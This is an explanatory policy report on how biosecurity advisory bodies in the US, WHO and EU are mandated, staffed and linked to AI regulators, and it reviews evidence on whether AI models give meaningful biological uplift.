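# Expert advisory bodies for emerging biological risks: composition, independence and how they share alerts with AI regulators

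## What biosecurity advisory bodies are and where AI enters their work

A biosecurity advisory body is a group of scientists and other specialists who watch for new biological dangers and advise a government or international organisation on how to respond. In the United States, this is the job of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal committee. The European Commission's draft Biotech Act would create an Advisory Group on Biosecurity with up to 25 experts. Such bodies first focused on laboratories, germs and outbreaks, but their work now also covers AI models, because these can help design biological molecules and guide a person through laboratory work. Under the European proposal, the group would pass warnings about such models to the experts who advise the EU's AI regulator. How far anyone should rely on those warnings depends on who sits on the body, who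 pays its members, who can dismiss them, what they accept as enough evidence, and where their warnings go.

### Biosecurity, biosafety and dual-use research

Biosecurity means measures against the theft, misuse or deliberate release of dangerous biological agents, such as disease-causing germs and toxins. Biosafety means measures against accidents with the same agents. For example, locking a freezer and recording everyone who opens it is biosecurity, while putting on gloves before opening it is biosafety. The two overlap. In GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026, Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman note that controls on who may handle dangerous material mainly prevent theft but also keep untrained people away from it. They argue that work on AI and biology has focused on deliberate misuse and neglected accidents, although AI is likely to lead hobbyists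 and poorly equipped laboratories to attempt more ambitious experiments.

Dual-use research is research done for good ends whose results could also cause serious harm. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of botulinum toxin. Several states pursued the toxin as a weapon, and doctors now inject tiny amounts of it, as botox, to treat migraines and smooth wrinkles. A study of the toxin could serve either purpose, and the researcher may not know which. According to Anthropic, most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat believed their work was basic or defensive science.

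### Adviser, regulator, evaluator, surveillance service

An adviser studies a question and gives an opinion, which the government is free to ignore. A regulator makes binding decisions. For the most capable AI models in Europe, the regulator is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. An evaluator tests models to find out what they can do. One example is Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its staff studied more than 30 advanced systems in two years, in areas including biology and chemistry. The institute can report that a model is dangerous, but it cannot itself take the model off the market.

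An outbreak-surveillance service looks for disease in patients, animals and sewage. The Pandora Report, a biodefence newsletter, gives two examples in *Biodefense Goes Local, H5N1 Hits Mink Farms, and AI Reshapes Bioweapons Risk* (2026). In Bethel, Alaska, a tribal health corporation found influenza in wastewater up to ten days before clinical data confirmed it. In 2026, Uganda detected a virus outbreak within six days, notified the authorities less than a day later and finished its first response measures within two days.

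Those Ugandan figures are a useful benchmark, but surveillance relies on traces that a disease has already left, and a dangerous AI model leaves none until somebody uses it. Any warning before then has to rest on tests and expert judgement, so evaluators and advisers matter much more here than in an ordinary outbreak.

AI companies in the United States consult federal officials about risks voluntarily, but *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes growing calls for the government to review new models and set safety standards, perhaps through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If companies could not decline a review, the body conducting it would no longer be only an evaluator.

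Advisory groups are either standing or one-off. A standing group is permanent, with a fixed membership, a secretariat and regular meetings. For example, the American council that advises the president on antibiotic-resistant bacteria was due to hold its 28th public meeting in September 2026. A one-off group answers one question and disperses. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, brought more than 50 experts together in Washington for a one-day meeting on AI and biology. One participant complained there that the research then shaping policy dated from 2024 and tested models built in 2022. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), came out the following January, and those seven months added to the delay. A standing group can revise its advice when a new model appears, provided that someone asks it to or its members are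 allowed to raise the matter themselves, whereas a one-off group has already dispersed.

### Two kinds of AI model

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks. The most familiar kind is the large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, which can explain a laboratory procedure or draft a letter. A biological AI model is one trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences. It may be very good at proposing a protein with a desired shape, even if it is useless for conversation. The term in the proposed Biotech Act is "AI models in biological applications".

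A general-purpose model might help more people do what specialists already can, by finding and organizing the relevant knowledge and explaining why an experiment failed. A biological model might let skilled people make something that nobody could make before. Participants at the Washington roundtable described these effects as lowering barriers and raising the ceiling. The *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and signed by several dozen biologists, AI researchers and officials, makes the same distinction. The first risk grows with the number of users. Advisers who look only at what beginners can do will miss the second, which may require only one competent team.

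The two kinds of model are increasingly used together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review by an international group of experts, describes general-purpose models that operate biological tools on a user's behalf, so a person can ask in ordinary language for work that once required training in the software. Nobody yet knows how much this adds to the risk.

The large AI companies have built filters into their chatbots, but most biological AI tools come from developers who have not added safeguards. One survey in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found safeguards of any sort in only 3% of 375 biological tools. Another study rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. A regulator who receives a warning about a company's chatbot can press the company to change it, but has no one to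 press once thousands of people have downloaded a model.

### The evidence in late 2026

AI models now outperform most specialists on tests of knowledge. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that, on computer-based biology tasks with possible harmful uses, novices with LLMs outscored novices with only the internet and even some experts. The groups were small. Ten people without a scientific background took the written and multiple-choice tests, and 47 with scientific training and some programming experience did the coding tasks.

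The largest public trial of LLM help with laboratory work is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone, with harmless materials, on tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and 77 also had the leading LLMs without the usual safety filters. Four of those 77 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the other 76 (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

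With nine finishers in all, the trial could hardly have detected a moderate effect, so it doesn't prove that AI makes no difference. The participants with LLMs got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and when Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success, with a range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The AI Security Institute reached a more worrying result on a narrower question. People without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus if they had AI, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The two findings are compatible because people who can write a workable plan may still be unable to carry it out.

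Both also concern models that are now old. In September 2026, Anthropic said tests had shown that its 2025 models were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could no longer give that assurance for its current models. The company admitted this uncertainty despite a commercial incentive to sound confident, but its statement is not a measurement of harm.

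Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* reported in August 2026 that scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute had used AI to write complete viral genomes. Of nearly 300 designs, 16 worked in the laboratory. All 16 infect only bacteria, and the purpose was medical, since such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics cannot. Pappas's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* adds that the new viruses are more than 90% similar to known ones and that the developers kept plant and animal viruses out of the training data. This precaution was largely voluntary. A few months earlier, NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) had described a period of refinement in the wider field, with large biological models still struggling with cases unlike their training data.

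Reactions in September ranged from alarmed to more measured. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) called for layers of defence before the capability becomes undeniable. Bettelheim and Owens reported a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of somebody developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The survey measures informed opinion, and the 70% figure combines experts who think AI already raises the risk with those who only expect it to.

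Sceptics think most of this effort measures the wrong thing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that written instructions were never the main obstacle. Much of what makes an experiment work is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people often cannot put into words and that others learn by working beside them. Her best example is a Soviet plant that received full protocols and samples for a weapon designed at another institute. Production took five years, and the staff could not close the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work alongside them. She adds that turning a designed agent into a weapon requires production, stabilisation, testing and delivery, which each need different skills, and that most assessments stop before reaching these stages. A beginner also cannot tell when an AI model's advice is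 wrong.

The trial supports her last point. In one task, the models often gave wrong answers about materials, and the participants who relied on them were no better than the others at requesting the right materials. Biological attacks also remain extremely rare, even though American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

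But this argument is most convincing when applied to lone beginners. A state laboratory, or a group that has recruited trained people, already has much of the tacit knowledge, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems. Kaelber, a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, takes an intermediate position in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026). He thinks AI already beats experts at certain design tasks and lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but cannot invent a virus from nothing or remove the need for biological supplies. This seems the best reading of the evidence so far, which suggests that AI increases what people with some skill can attempt, though by an unknown amount. The case that it does the same for untrained individuals is much weaker.

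Better data will come slowly, because directly testing whether AI helps people make biological weapons could break national security law or the treaty that bans those weapons, and publishing the results might help an attacker. So researchers use harmless tasks instead, and governments classify much of what they learn. As long as this continues, advisers will have to give opinions based on incomplete evidence.

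### The life of an alert

If a new AI model helps beginners complete a stage of laboratory work that they used to fail, there are five steps between the first suspicion of this and any change to the model.

1. *Notice.* Someone sees the problem. Usually this will be an evaluator, an independent researcher or the company's own staff; a surveillance service comes into it only if people or animals fall ill.
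2. *Assess.* The standing advisory group works out what the model really changes, for whom, and at which stage of the work. It may ask the evaluator for more tests.
3. *Decide.* The members of the group settle whether the evidence justifies a warning.
4. *Transmit.* The group's chair or secretariat sends the warning on. Under the European proposal it would go to the AI Act Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who can raise a qualified alert, meaning a formal, reasoned warning that a particular model may pose a serious risk, with the AI Office.
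5. *Act.* The regulator decides what to require of the company, and the company carries it out.

At present a company may do nearly all of this by itself. In May 2026 an automated filter at Anthropic blocked a request for help with virus research. The company's investigators concluded that the work was of serious concern, banned the accounts and informed government authorities and other AI developers, but the operator of the service behind the request was back within days.

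## Mandates: who may raise a question

Advisers can assess a dangerous AI model only after somebody puts it on their agenda. The group's founding text, which may be a law, a charter or terms of reference, sets out who can do this. In some groups any member can, while in others only a minister or an official can. If that person does not know about the model or prefers to avoid the subject, the experts never assess it, even if they are worried about it.

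The founding text also limits which subjects a body can discuss. A board that oversees biomedical research can discuss a university laboratory that alters a virus, but a company that trains a general-purpose chatbot falls outside its remit because it is not doing biomedical research, even if the chatbot could later help somebody make the same alteration. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes a "streetlight effect" across the American system, in which each office recognises only the concerns that its existing tools can address.

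Mandates broadly follow three designs. An on-request body answers the questions that officials send it. A body with own-initiative power may also take up questions that nobody has asked it. A body with a monitoring duty must keep watching a field and report on it, whether or not anything alarming has happened. Many bodies combine these designs, and their practice can differ considerably from their founding texts.

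### The NSABB: a board that waits to be asked

The NSABB has met since 2005, but its present legal basis dates from December 2022, when Congress added section 283r, *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity*, to title 42 of the U.S. Code. The Secretary of Health and Human Services must establish the board through the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. The board must advise federal departments on the biosafety and biosecurity oversight of biomedical research, including dual-use research that the government conducts or supports.

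That duty does not require the board to wait for a request. The words "when requested by the Secretary" come from an older provision, from 2006, and apply only to a training curriculum for workers in maximum-containment laboratories and to periodic reviews of whether the country has enough such laboratories. A determined chair could argue that Congress left the board free to choose its other subjects.

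The charter gives the board's chair little room to raise a question. As published on NIH's web page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, it says the board addresses issues "at the request of the United States Government". An NIH employee, the designated federal officer, approves or calls every meeting and prepares and approves every agenda. The same officer sets up any working groups and can adjourn a meeting in the public interest. The Secretary may direct the board to other issues within its field, but the members have no such right. To discuss a new AI model, they would need a government employee to call or approve a meeting and put the item on the agenda.

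They would also need someone to follow the AI industry. The charter puts the board's running costs at $147,127 a year, plus a fifth of one employee's working time, which is enough to organise meetings but not to do that work. The board advises the Secretary, the NIH director and other relevant departments, and the charter does not require any of them to reply.

A board that advises only on request can still be influential when someone asks for its advice. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, traces the term "gain-of-function research of concern" to the NSABB. The board proposed the term in 2016, during a government review of experiments that might make viruses more transmissible or more deadly, and Congress and the press still use it. The board's best-known case, its advice on two bird-flu papers in 2011–2012, also began with a government request.

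Since 2022 the government has given the board, which has a small budget, two main jobs. One was to review the rules for dual-use research and for experiments on enhanced pathogens, which are germs that scientists have made more dangerous. Dev writes in *NSABB Recommends New Biosecurity Oversight Framework* that the members approved their report on 27 January 2023, less than a year after they began serious work on the review. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private panel that studies American biodefence, says the report informed the policy that the government adopted in 2024.

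The board's other job was on AI. On 21 November 2024, officials asked it for ways to identify and reduce the risks of computer-based biology, including biological design tools and the datasets behind them. They wanted advice on seven matters, including how to test whether AI models can help with dual-use tasks, how companies might check their customers' identities, and when developers should restrict access to a model instead of releasing it. The agenda for that day (NSABB, 2024) schedules an hour for the whole meeting, including 25 minutes for officials' opening remarks, 15 for them to present the request, and 15 for the board to discuss it and the next steps.

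NIH lists no board meeting after November 2024. The page still shows the AI request as current work, and it was updated in 2025 or later, since its roster includes an acting head of the infectious-disease institute who took that post in 2025. The most recent report on the page dates from March 2023, but the list omits the board's 2016 advice, so a missing report is weak evidence that the board gave no advice. The lack of meetings is stronger evidence, because under the charter a working group cannot report directly to officials unless a statute allows it, and the full board must first deliberate on its recommendations. If the board has not met since November 2024, it has almost certainly given no formal advice on AI in 2025 or 2026.

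The board may not be able to meet. Its charter, filed on 7 April 2024, was due to expire after two years unless the government renewed it. NIH's *Office of the Director; Notice of Charter Renewal* (2018) is an example of the usual process, a short public notice shortly before 7 April that extends the charter for two more years. NIH's page for the board still carries the 2024 charter. Congress requires the board to exist, so an expired charter would not abolish it, but federal law forbids an advisory committee to act until a new charter is filed.

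The NSABB has gone long periods without meeting before. Under its charter, the board is expected to meet about three times a year, but NIH lists only five meetings since the start of 2018. None took place between 23 January 2020 and 28 February 2022, while governments and scientists argued over whether a laboratory accident had started the COVID-19 pandemic. The board was responsible for oversight of risky virus research, though not for finding the pandemic's origin. Its members could not have called a meeting themselves if they had wanted to offer a view.

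The AI request has also lost its policy basis. Officials had framed it around the 2024 policy on dual-use research, which the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced in July 2026 without mentioning the NSABB. A body that works on request is vulnerable to changes in government. The officials who made this request left office two months later, and their successors had other priorities.

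### Advisers to the WHO and the EU

The World Health Organization (WHO) has two advisory groups that deal with the same dangers. Its technical advisory group on the responsible use of the life sciences and dual-use research advises it on research that others could misuse, including how countries might apply WHO's 2022 guidance. The Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), created in 2021, advises on how to investigate where new germs come from. WHO also asked SAGO to assess the evidence on COVID-19.

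SAGO's remit is broad enough to include a germ built with the help of AI, but SAGO would examine it only after the germ had appeared. The dual-use group can consider research before any harm occurs, so it is the more natural place to discuss AI models. Both groups advise WHO's secretariat, which supports their meetings and decides what happens to the advice. Neither can order a country or a company to answer its questions. SAGO had a mandate to investigate the origin of COVID-19 but lacked the material to settle it. It reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence pointed to a spillover from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident, partly because China had not supplied early patients' virus sequences and details of laboratory work in Wuhan. Advisers who wanted to examine an unreleased AI model would have the same difficulty getting material from its developer.

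Regulation 2022/2371, the EU law on serious cross-border threats to health, provides for an advisory committee of independent experts on public health emergencies. The European Commission or the Health Security Committee, where national health officials sit, can ask the advisory committee whether a threat amounts to an emergency at EU level, when the emergency has ended and how to respond.

This works for an epidemic because, by the time anyone needs to know whether an outbreak is an EU-wide emergency, there are patients to count and officials know to ask. Nothing comparable alerts officials to a dangerous AI model, so they would have no grounds to ask the committee about it. The Commission's draft Biotech Act would fill part of this gap with the separate Advisory Group on Biosecurity.

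### A duty to keep watching

One remedy is to require a body to monitor the field continuously. The U.S. Government's July 2026 policy does this in a single sentence: the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will set up an interagency group to follow developments where biology and AI meet. The policy gives the group no power to approve, restrict or examine anything, although Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) described it as a new oversight body.

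The text also does not specify the group's members, how often they meet, to whom they report, or whether their findings will be public. The same document describes in much more detail another new body, which will review proposals for potentially dangerous experiments. It lists that body's fields of expertise, rules out conflicts of interest, requires an annual public report and sets a 90-day deadline for creating the body.

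A group of officials has advantages for monitoring because its members can read intelligence reports and raise a subject with their own departments without permission. But they work for the administration whose approach to AI they would have to question, and the policy does not require them to consult outside scientists. The policy's funding ban also excludes purely computational research, unless it involves countries, institutions or people that the government has listed as a concern. If the group found a dangerous biological model, it would need authority from another source to act.

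Outside experts can also have a mandate to monitor emerging risks. The National Biodefense Science Board advises the American health secretary and the department's preparedness agency, ASPR. According to ASPR's *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board (NBSB)* (2026), its 13 voting members advise on "current and future trends, challenges, and opportunities" in the life sciences as they relate to biological and other threats. Only one of its tasks, advice on biodefence research programmes, depends on a request from the Secretary. The board also sends its findings to committees of Congress, so the department could not easily suppress a warning.

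On paper, this board is much better placed than the NSABB to notice a dangerous AI model, but in practice it seems to have been almost as quiet. In August 2026 ASPR's *National Biodefense Science Board Meetings* listed no upcoming meetings, although members are supposed to attend at least two public ones a year. A duty to follow trends achieves little if nobody has to hold the meetings. In October ASPR invited applications for new members, so the board may revive.

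Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology as a temporary body with a broad mandate. Four of its eleven commissioners were sitting members of Congress, who could introduce bills based on its advice. The NSABB has never had legislators among its members. The Federation of American Scientists reports that in 2025 the commission concluded unanimously that the weakness of American biosecurity was structural and that the country needed a single dedicated institution. As a first legislative step, a bill introduced in 2026 would require the White House to plan how to consolidate the scattered authorities.

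The commission is due to dissolve on 31 December 2026. At a closing event on 17 November, members of Congress, officials and industry experts discussed how to continue its work, according to the Pandora Report. A temporary commission can be frank because it isn't seeking renewal, and it can look at the whole system instead of one agency's part of it. But it can't alert anyone to models released after it dissolves. The commission's central recommendation was, in effect, that a permanent body should take over the monitoring.

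### The Trieste exercise

The Biological Weapons Convention has long lacked a scientific advisory body. In February 2024, a group of scientists tried out a possible version of one, with AI as the trial topic. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 national academies, organised the trial with the American academies. It invited 38 participants from 32 countries, covering all five UN regional groups, to a two-day meeting in Trieste, Italy, and 20 observers to join online.

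The exercise copied a "hybrid" design that the treaty's members were then considering. In that design, a large body open to experts from every member state gathers information on a topic, and a smaller body of specialists then studies it. The organisers held the open stage online in November 2023 and used it to narrow the questions for the meeting in Trieste. There, the smaller group heard three briefings and split into two groups for discussion. It considered how AI might help or harm biotechnology, international cooperation and security. Participants could use what they heard but not attribute it to anyone.

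According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*, the participants singled out AI-assisted protein design as immediately relevant to the treaty because someone could use it to design toxins or infectious proteins. They suggested a temporary working group to study this, a primer on AI for member states, and a regular agenda item on AI for any future scientific body. They also noted that nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI.

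The speed was encouraging, up to a point. Fifteen weeks separated the online meeting from the one in Trieste, and by the end of the second day the participants had a draft they accepted as an accurate record, which is quick for an international body. But the small group raised many of the same issues as the large one, and its main proposal on the most urgent subject was that another group should study it. Advisers deciding whether a particular model was dangerous would have needed that other group and more weeks.

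The participants agreed easily because the exercise required little agreement. They did not attempt recommendations, they endorsed the report informally, and the report could include both views where they differed. For example, it says that AI could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and shortly afterwards that AI could widen it, with a note acknowledging the apparent contradiction. This is an honest way to record a discussion, but a regulator who has to act on a warning needs advisers to choose between conflicting views.

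The scientists in Trieste also came by invitation, and they named no company or country as a danger. The organisers judged the exercise a success in simulating both how to convene such a body and how it would deliberate. It showed that experts from very different countries can discuss AI and biology productively, but it could not test whether governments would let them do so under the treaty, where members decide by consensus and a single objection can block a new body. Members agreed at a 2022 review conference to work towards a scientific mechanism, but their working group ended its December 2024 session, ten months after Trieste, without agreeing on one.

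The Trieste exercise did not address who chooses the topic; the organisers chose it. In a real treaty body, a state with something to hide would have reason to keep a subject off the agenda, and could do so if choosing a topic also required consensus.

### Own-initiative power and mission creep

The best argument for letting an advisory body raise questions on its own initiative is that officials cannot ask about a danger they have not noticed. A specialist in virus engineering may see within days that a new AI model gives good advice on a step where beginners usually fail, while an official without that training may miss it. Even a well-informed official may hesitate to ask, because asking creates a record, and after an alarming answer the government has to either act or explain why it did not. The NSABB was silent for two years during the pandemic, when outside advice on virus research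 would have been most useful and most awkward.

But letting a body choose its own subjects raises the worry of mission creep, the gradual spread of its work beyond its original purpose. Biologists might drift into general AI policy, where they have no special expertise, or choose subjects because they are in the news. Participants in Trieste saw some risk of this in their own field, warning that worry about AI could draw attention away from traditional biological threats, which are more likely and may offer an attacker an easier path. If a body issues too many unrequested opinions, officials will read them less carefully and perhaps share less information with it.

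It is reasonable to worry that letting members raise their own questions will cause mission creep, but requests from officials can cause it too. The largest recent expansion of the NSABB's remit came in November 2024, when the government asked this small board on biomedical research to advise on AI evaluations, customer checks and the terms on which companies release models.

A founding text can also limit which subjects a body may address without limiting who may raise them. EU food law does this for the European Food Safety Authority, which may issue scientific opinions on its own initiative, but only on matters within its mission. A biosecurity group could likewise be free to raise one narrow question, such as whether a given AI model makes serious biological harm easier, but have no standing on copyright, jobs or chatbots in schools. If its members go beyond that question, the Commission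 or the ministry can cite the text.

The two mistakes also differ in how much harm they can do. Advisers who discuss a model that turns out to be harmless lose an afternoon, provided they hold the discussion before they announce anything. If nobody lets them discuss a dangerous one, the mistake may become apparent only after someone has used the model. This favours a low bar for opening a discussion, but it does not settle how much evidence members should want before they send a warning.

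For a right to raise questions to mean much, members need practical powers that the NSABB's charter does not give them. A set share of members, perhaps a third, should be able to force an item onto the agenda and call a meeting without an official's consent. Experts with full-time jobs elsewhere will miss most new models, so they also need staff to follow these between meetings. Whoever receives the advice should have to answer it in writing by a deadline. This would discourage officials from ignoring good advice and members from sending advice they could not defend.

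## How members are chosen

An advisory body's right to raise questions only helps if one of its members can recognise a dangerous model, and different experts recognise different dangers. A virologist may notice that a chatbot's advice would rescue a failing experiment, while a machine-learning researcher may notice that the company tested the chatbot badly. Whoever picks the members therefore influences which warnings the body can give.

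The AI Act Scientific Panel, which would receive the biosecurity group's warnings, is the most useful case to examine in detail because its selection rules and membership are public.

### Filling the panel's 60 seats

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules and caps the panel at 60 experts. The Commission decides the number for each two-year term after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It chose the maximum for the first term and has promised to reconsider the cap based on experience.

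The next step was to choose the fields. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) lists eight, and candidates had to show expertise in at least one:

- testing what models can do
- methods of risk assessment
- technical safeguards
- misuse and other risks from deployed models
- offensive cyber capabilities
- AI companies' own security
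- emergent risks, such as deceptive behaviour
- measuring the computing power used in training

Biology appears only in the misuse field, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks along with manipulation, discrimination, loss of control and several other subjects. The call reserved no seats for any field, so it did not require the Commission to appoint a biologist.

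Applications were open from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Candidates sent a statement of motivation, a CV and a declaration of interests. They could add a letter from a public authority in their country vouching for their expertise.

Candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and "proven scientific impact" in research on AI or its effects. They could not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one. The research requirement is sensible for an AI panel, but it puts biologists at a disadvantage. Someone who has spent thirty years growing dangerous viruses but has never published on AI might not meet it, even though that person could judge better than almost anyone whether a model's laboratory advice would work.

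It is much less clear how the Commission ranked the eligible candidates. Zenner (2025) reports in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that hundreds of people applied, but the call attaches no points or weights to its criteria. Published scores would let outsiders check whether a virologist lost a seat to an economist on merit. But if the Commission selected by score alone, the top 60 candidates might all be good at the same thing, and a panel has to cover its subject as a group.

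The regulation then limits the choice by nationality and gender. The panel should include one to three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, the other members of the European Economic Area (EEA). Nationals of these 30 countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 of the 60. The minimum of one per country does not hold if nobody suitable applies or if meeting it would leave a gap in expertise. If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender.

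The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, nearly a year after the call opened. Members serve in a personal capacity for two years and can be reappointed. Eligible candidates who are not appointed go on a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace a member who leaves early. The panel recommends a chair and a vice-chair by simple majority, and the Commission appoints them. The members recommended Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

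All 60 members serve the same two-year term, so the entire membership comes up for renewal in mid-2028. By contrast, members of the US National Science Board, which advises the president and Congress on science policy, serve six years, and only a third leave at a time, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. The shared term lets the Commission change the panel's mix of fields as AI changes, but replacing every member at once could leave the panel with no one who remembers how it handled its last alert.

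### How many members know biosecurity

The European Commission's list of members shows 49 nationals of EU and EEA countries and 11 from elsewhere. Every EU country has at least one member, and seven have the maximum of three. Liechtenstein is the only eligible country without a member.

Two members clearly specialise in biosecurity. Cassidy Nelson directs biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, as GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter for the field, reported in July. Jassi Pannu is a physician who works on AI and biological risk at Johns Hopkins University. Some of the AI researchers may also have studied biological misuse, so two is a minimum. Members in neighbouring fields are harder to count. The University of Geneva's *Katarzyna Wac selected as a leading expert* (2026) gives Wac's expertise as AI and digital health, which is useful on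 this kind of panel but doesn't prepare someone to judge a virology protocol.

The panel can issue an alert only if a simple majority of its members, 31, vote for it. A biological alert supported by Nelson and Pannu would still need 29 other votes. The specialists would have more influence over drafting, because the Commission may assign each task to a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. Two biosecurity experts could fill most of that team, but if one were ill or had a conflict of interest, only one specialist would remain. Members may also start an alert themselves, but they would not be paid for that work, because the regulation provides fees only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

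Much of a biological alert concerns AI, so this shortage matters less than it might seem. The panel has plenty of people who can do the necessary checks on whether the testers switched off the model's safety filters, whether the comparison group had internet access, and whether the result would hold for the version that the public uses. It is much less able to judge whether the laboratory step that the model made easier was ever the hard one. Experts in machine learning could easily overlook the kind of tacit knowledge that the Soviet plant lacked.

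On such points, most members would have to trust Nelson, Pannu or a written opinion from the proposed Advisory Group on Biosecurity. They might approve an alert they could not check, or block a sound one because they could not follow it. Methodical researchers used to asking for data seem more likely to block a sound alert, particularly if the data are secret.

Psychologists have studied a small-scale version of this problem in "hidden profile" experiments, where each member of a group receives some facts that everybody has and others that nobody else has, and the group can find the best answer only by pooling them. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups. The groups were about eight times less likely to find the answer than groups whose members all had the full information, and they talked far more about the facts they shared than about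 those that only one person knew. These were mostly short exercises with students, and nobody seems to have run a comparable test on biosecurity or AI panels, so the size of the effect may be different there. The finding is still a good reason to worry about a panel where two people hold most of the relevant knowledge.

### Two American boards compared

In 2024, officials asked the NSABB for advice on how to test AI models. Its charter, which NIH publishes, lists 21 fields and perspectives from which members might come, including plant health, food production, export controls and scientific publishing, but not computing or AI. The health secretary can add other fields, but none of the five voting members on the published roster has a job title that suggests work in machine learning.

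The National Biodefense Science Board reserves 12 of its 13 seats for particular types of member. ASPR's *National Biodefense Science Board Charter*, which the health secretary approved in August 2026, allots four seats to industry, four to academia, and one each to a practising healthcare professional, a representative of healthcare consumers, a specialist in children's health, and a state, tribal, territorial or local health official. The remaining seat is for anyone else the secretary considers appropriate.

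| | AI Act Scientific Panel | NSABB | National Biodefense Science Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting seats | 60 | Up to 25; five names on the roster | 13 |
| Who appoints | European Commission, after an open call | US health secretary | US health secretary; open call in autumn 2026 |
| Term | Two years, renewable, all ending together | Up to four years, overlapping | Three years; no more than three terms |
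| Main fields | General-purpose AI and its risks | Biology, public health, ethics, security | Medicine, public health, biotechnology |
| Industry | No employees or contractors of AI providers | May hold seats | Four reserved seats |
| Government officials | None as representatives | Non-voting members | Non-voting members, if the secretary wants them |

Reserved seats guarantee that a pediatrician takes part when the board discusses vaccine doses. But Congress drew up the list of seats before large language models existed, so an AI specialist can join only by taking the last open seat or one of those for industry and academia. The AI panel's call avoided this rigidity by reserving no seats, but that meant no field was sure to be represented. For the Advisory Group on Biosecurity, a reasonable compromise would be to guarantee a few seats each for laboratory virologists and for people who test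 AI models, and leave the rest open.

Written criteria are also weaker when they are easy to change. In the United States, the health secretary rewrote the charter of the committee that advises on vaccines. AONL's *HHS releases new charter for vaccine committee* reports that the charter used to require vaccine experts and now calls for members who "collectively represent a balanced range" of relevant expertise. Almost any group of doctors and scientists could claim to meet that standard. The AI panel's criteria are in a regulation that member states had to approve, so they would be harder for one official to loosen.

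Seats can also stay empty. The NSABB's roster has 20 fewer voting members than its charter allows. In the *Final Letter to HHS on Understaffing of NIH Advisory Councils* (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026), members of Congress complained that the department had added only one person in a year across 24 councils that help decide research grants. Those councils do different work from the NSABB, but the same secretary is responsible for filling seats on both. If enough terms are about to expire, a minister who dislikes a board's likely advice can leave the seats empty instead of dismissing anyone.

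### Size and speed

A small body can meet at short notice, and its members can all read the same file. The NSABB needs a majority of its appointed voting members for a quorum, so with five on the roster, three would be enough. But three people cannot cover virology, laboratory safety, AI testing and intelligence, and one absence could leave a whole field unrepresented. A large body covers more fields and can lose a member without much harm. WHO chose 27 experts for SAGO, a size between these extremes.

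The EU deals with the problem of size by having a few members do the work and the others vote on it. The panel's rules of procedure must also provide for a "silence procedure", in which a text usually passes unless members object by a deadline. This would save weeks on routine opinions, but it would be a poor way to approve an alert because members who had never opened the file would be counted as consenting.

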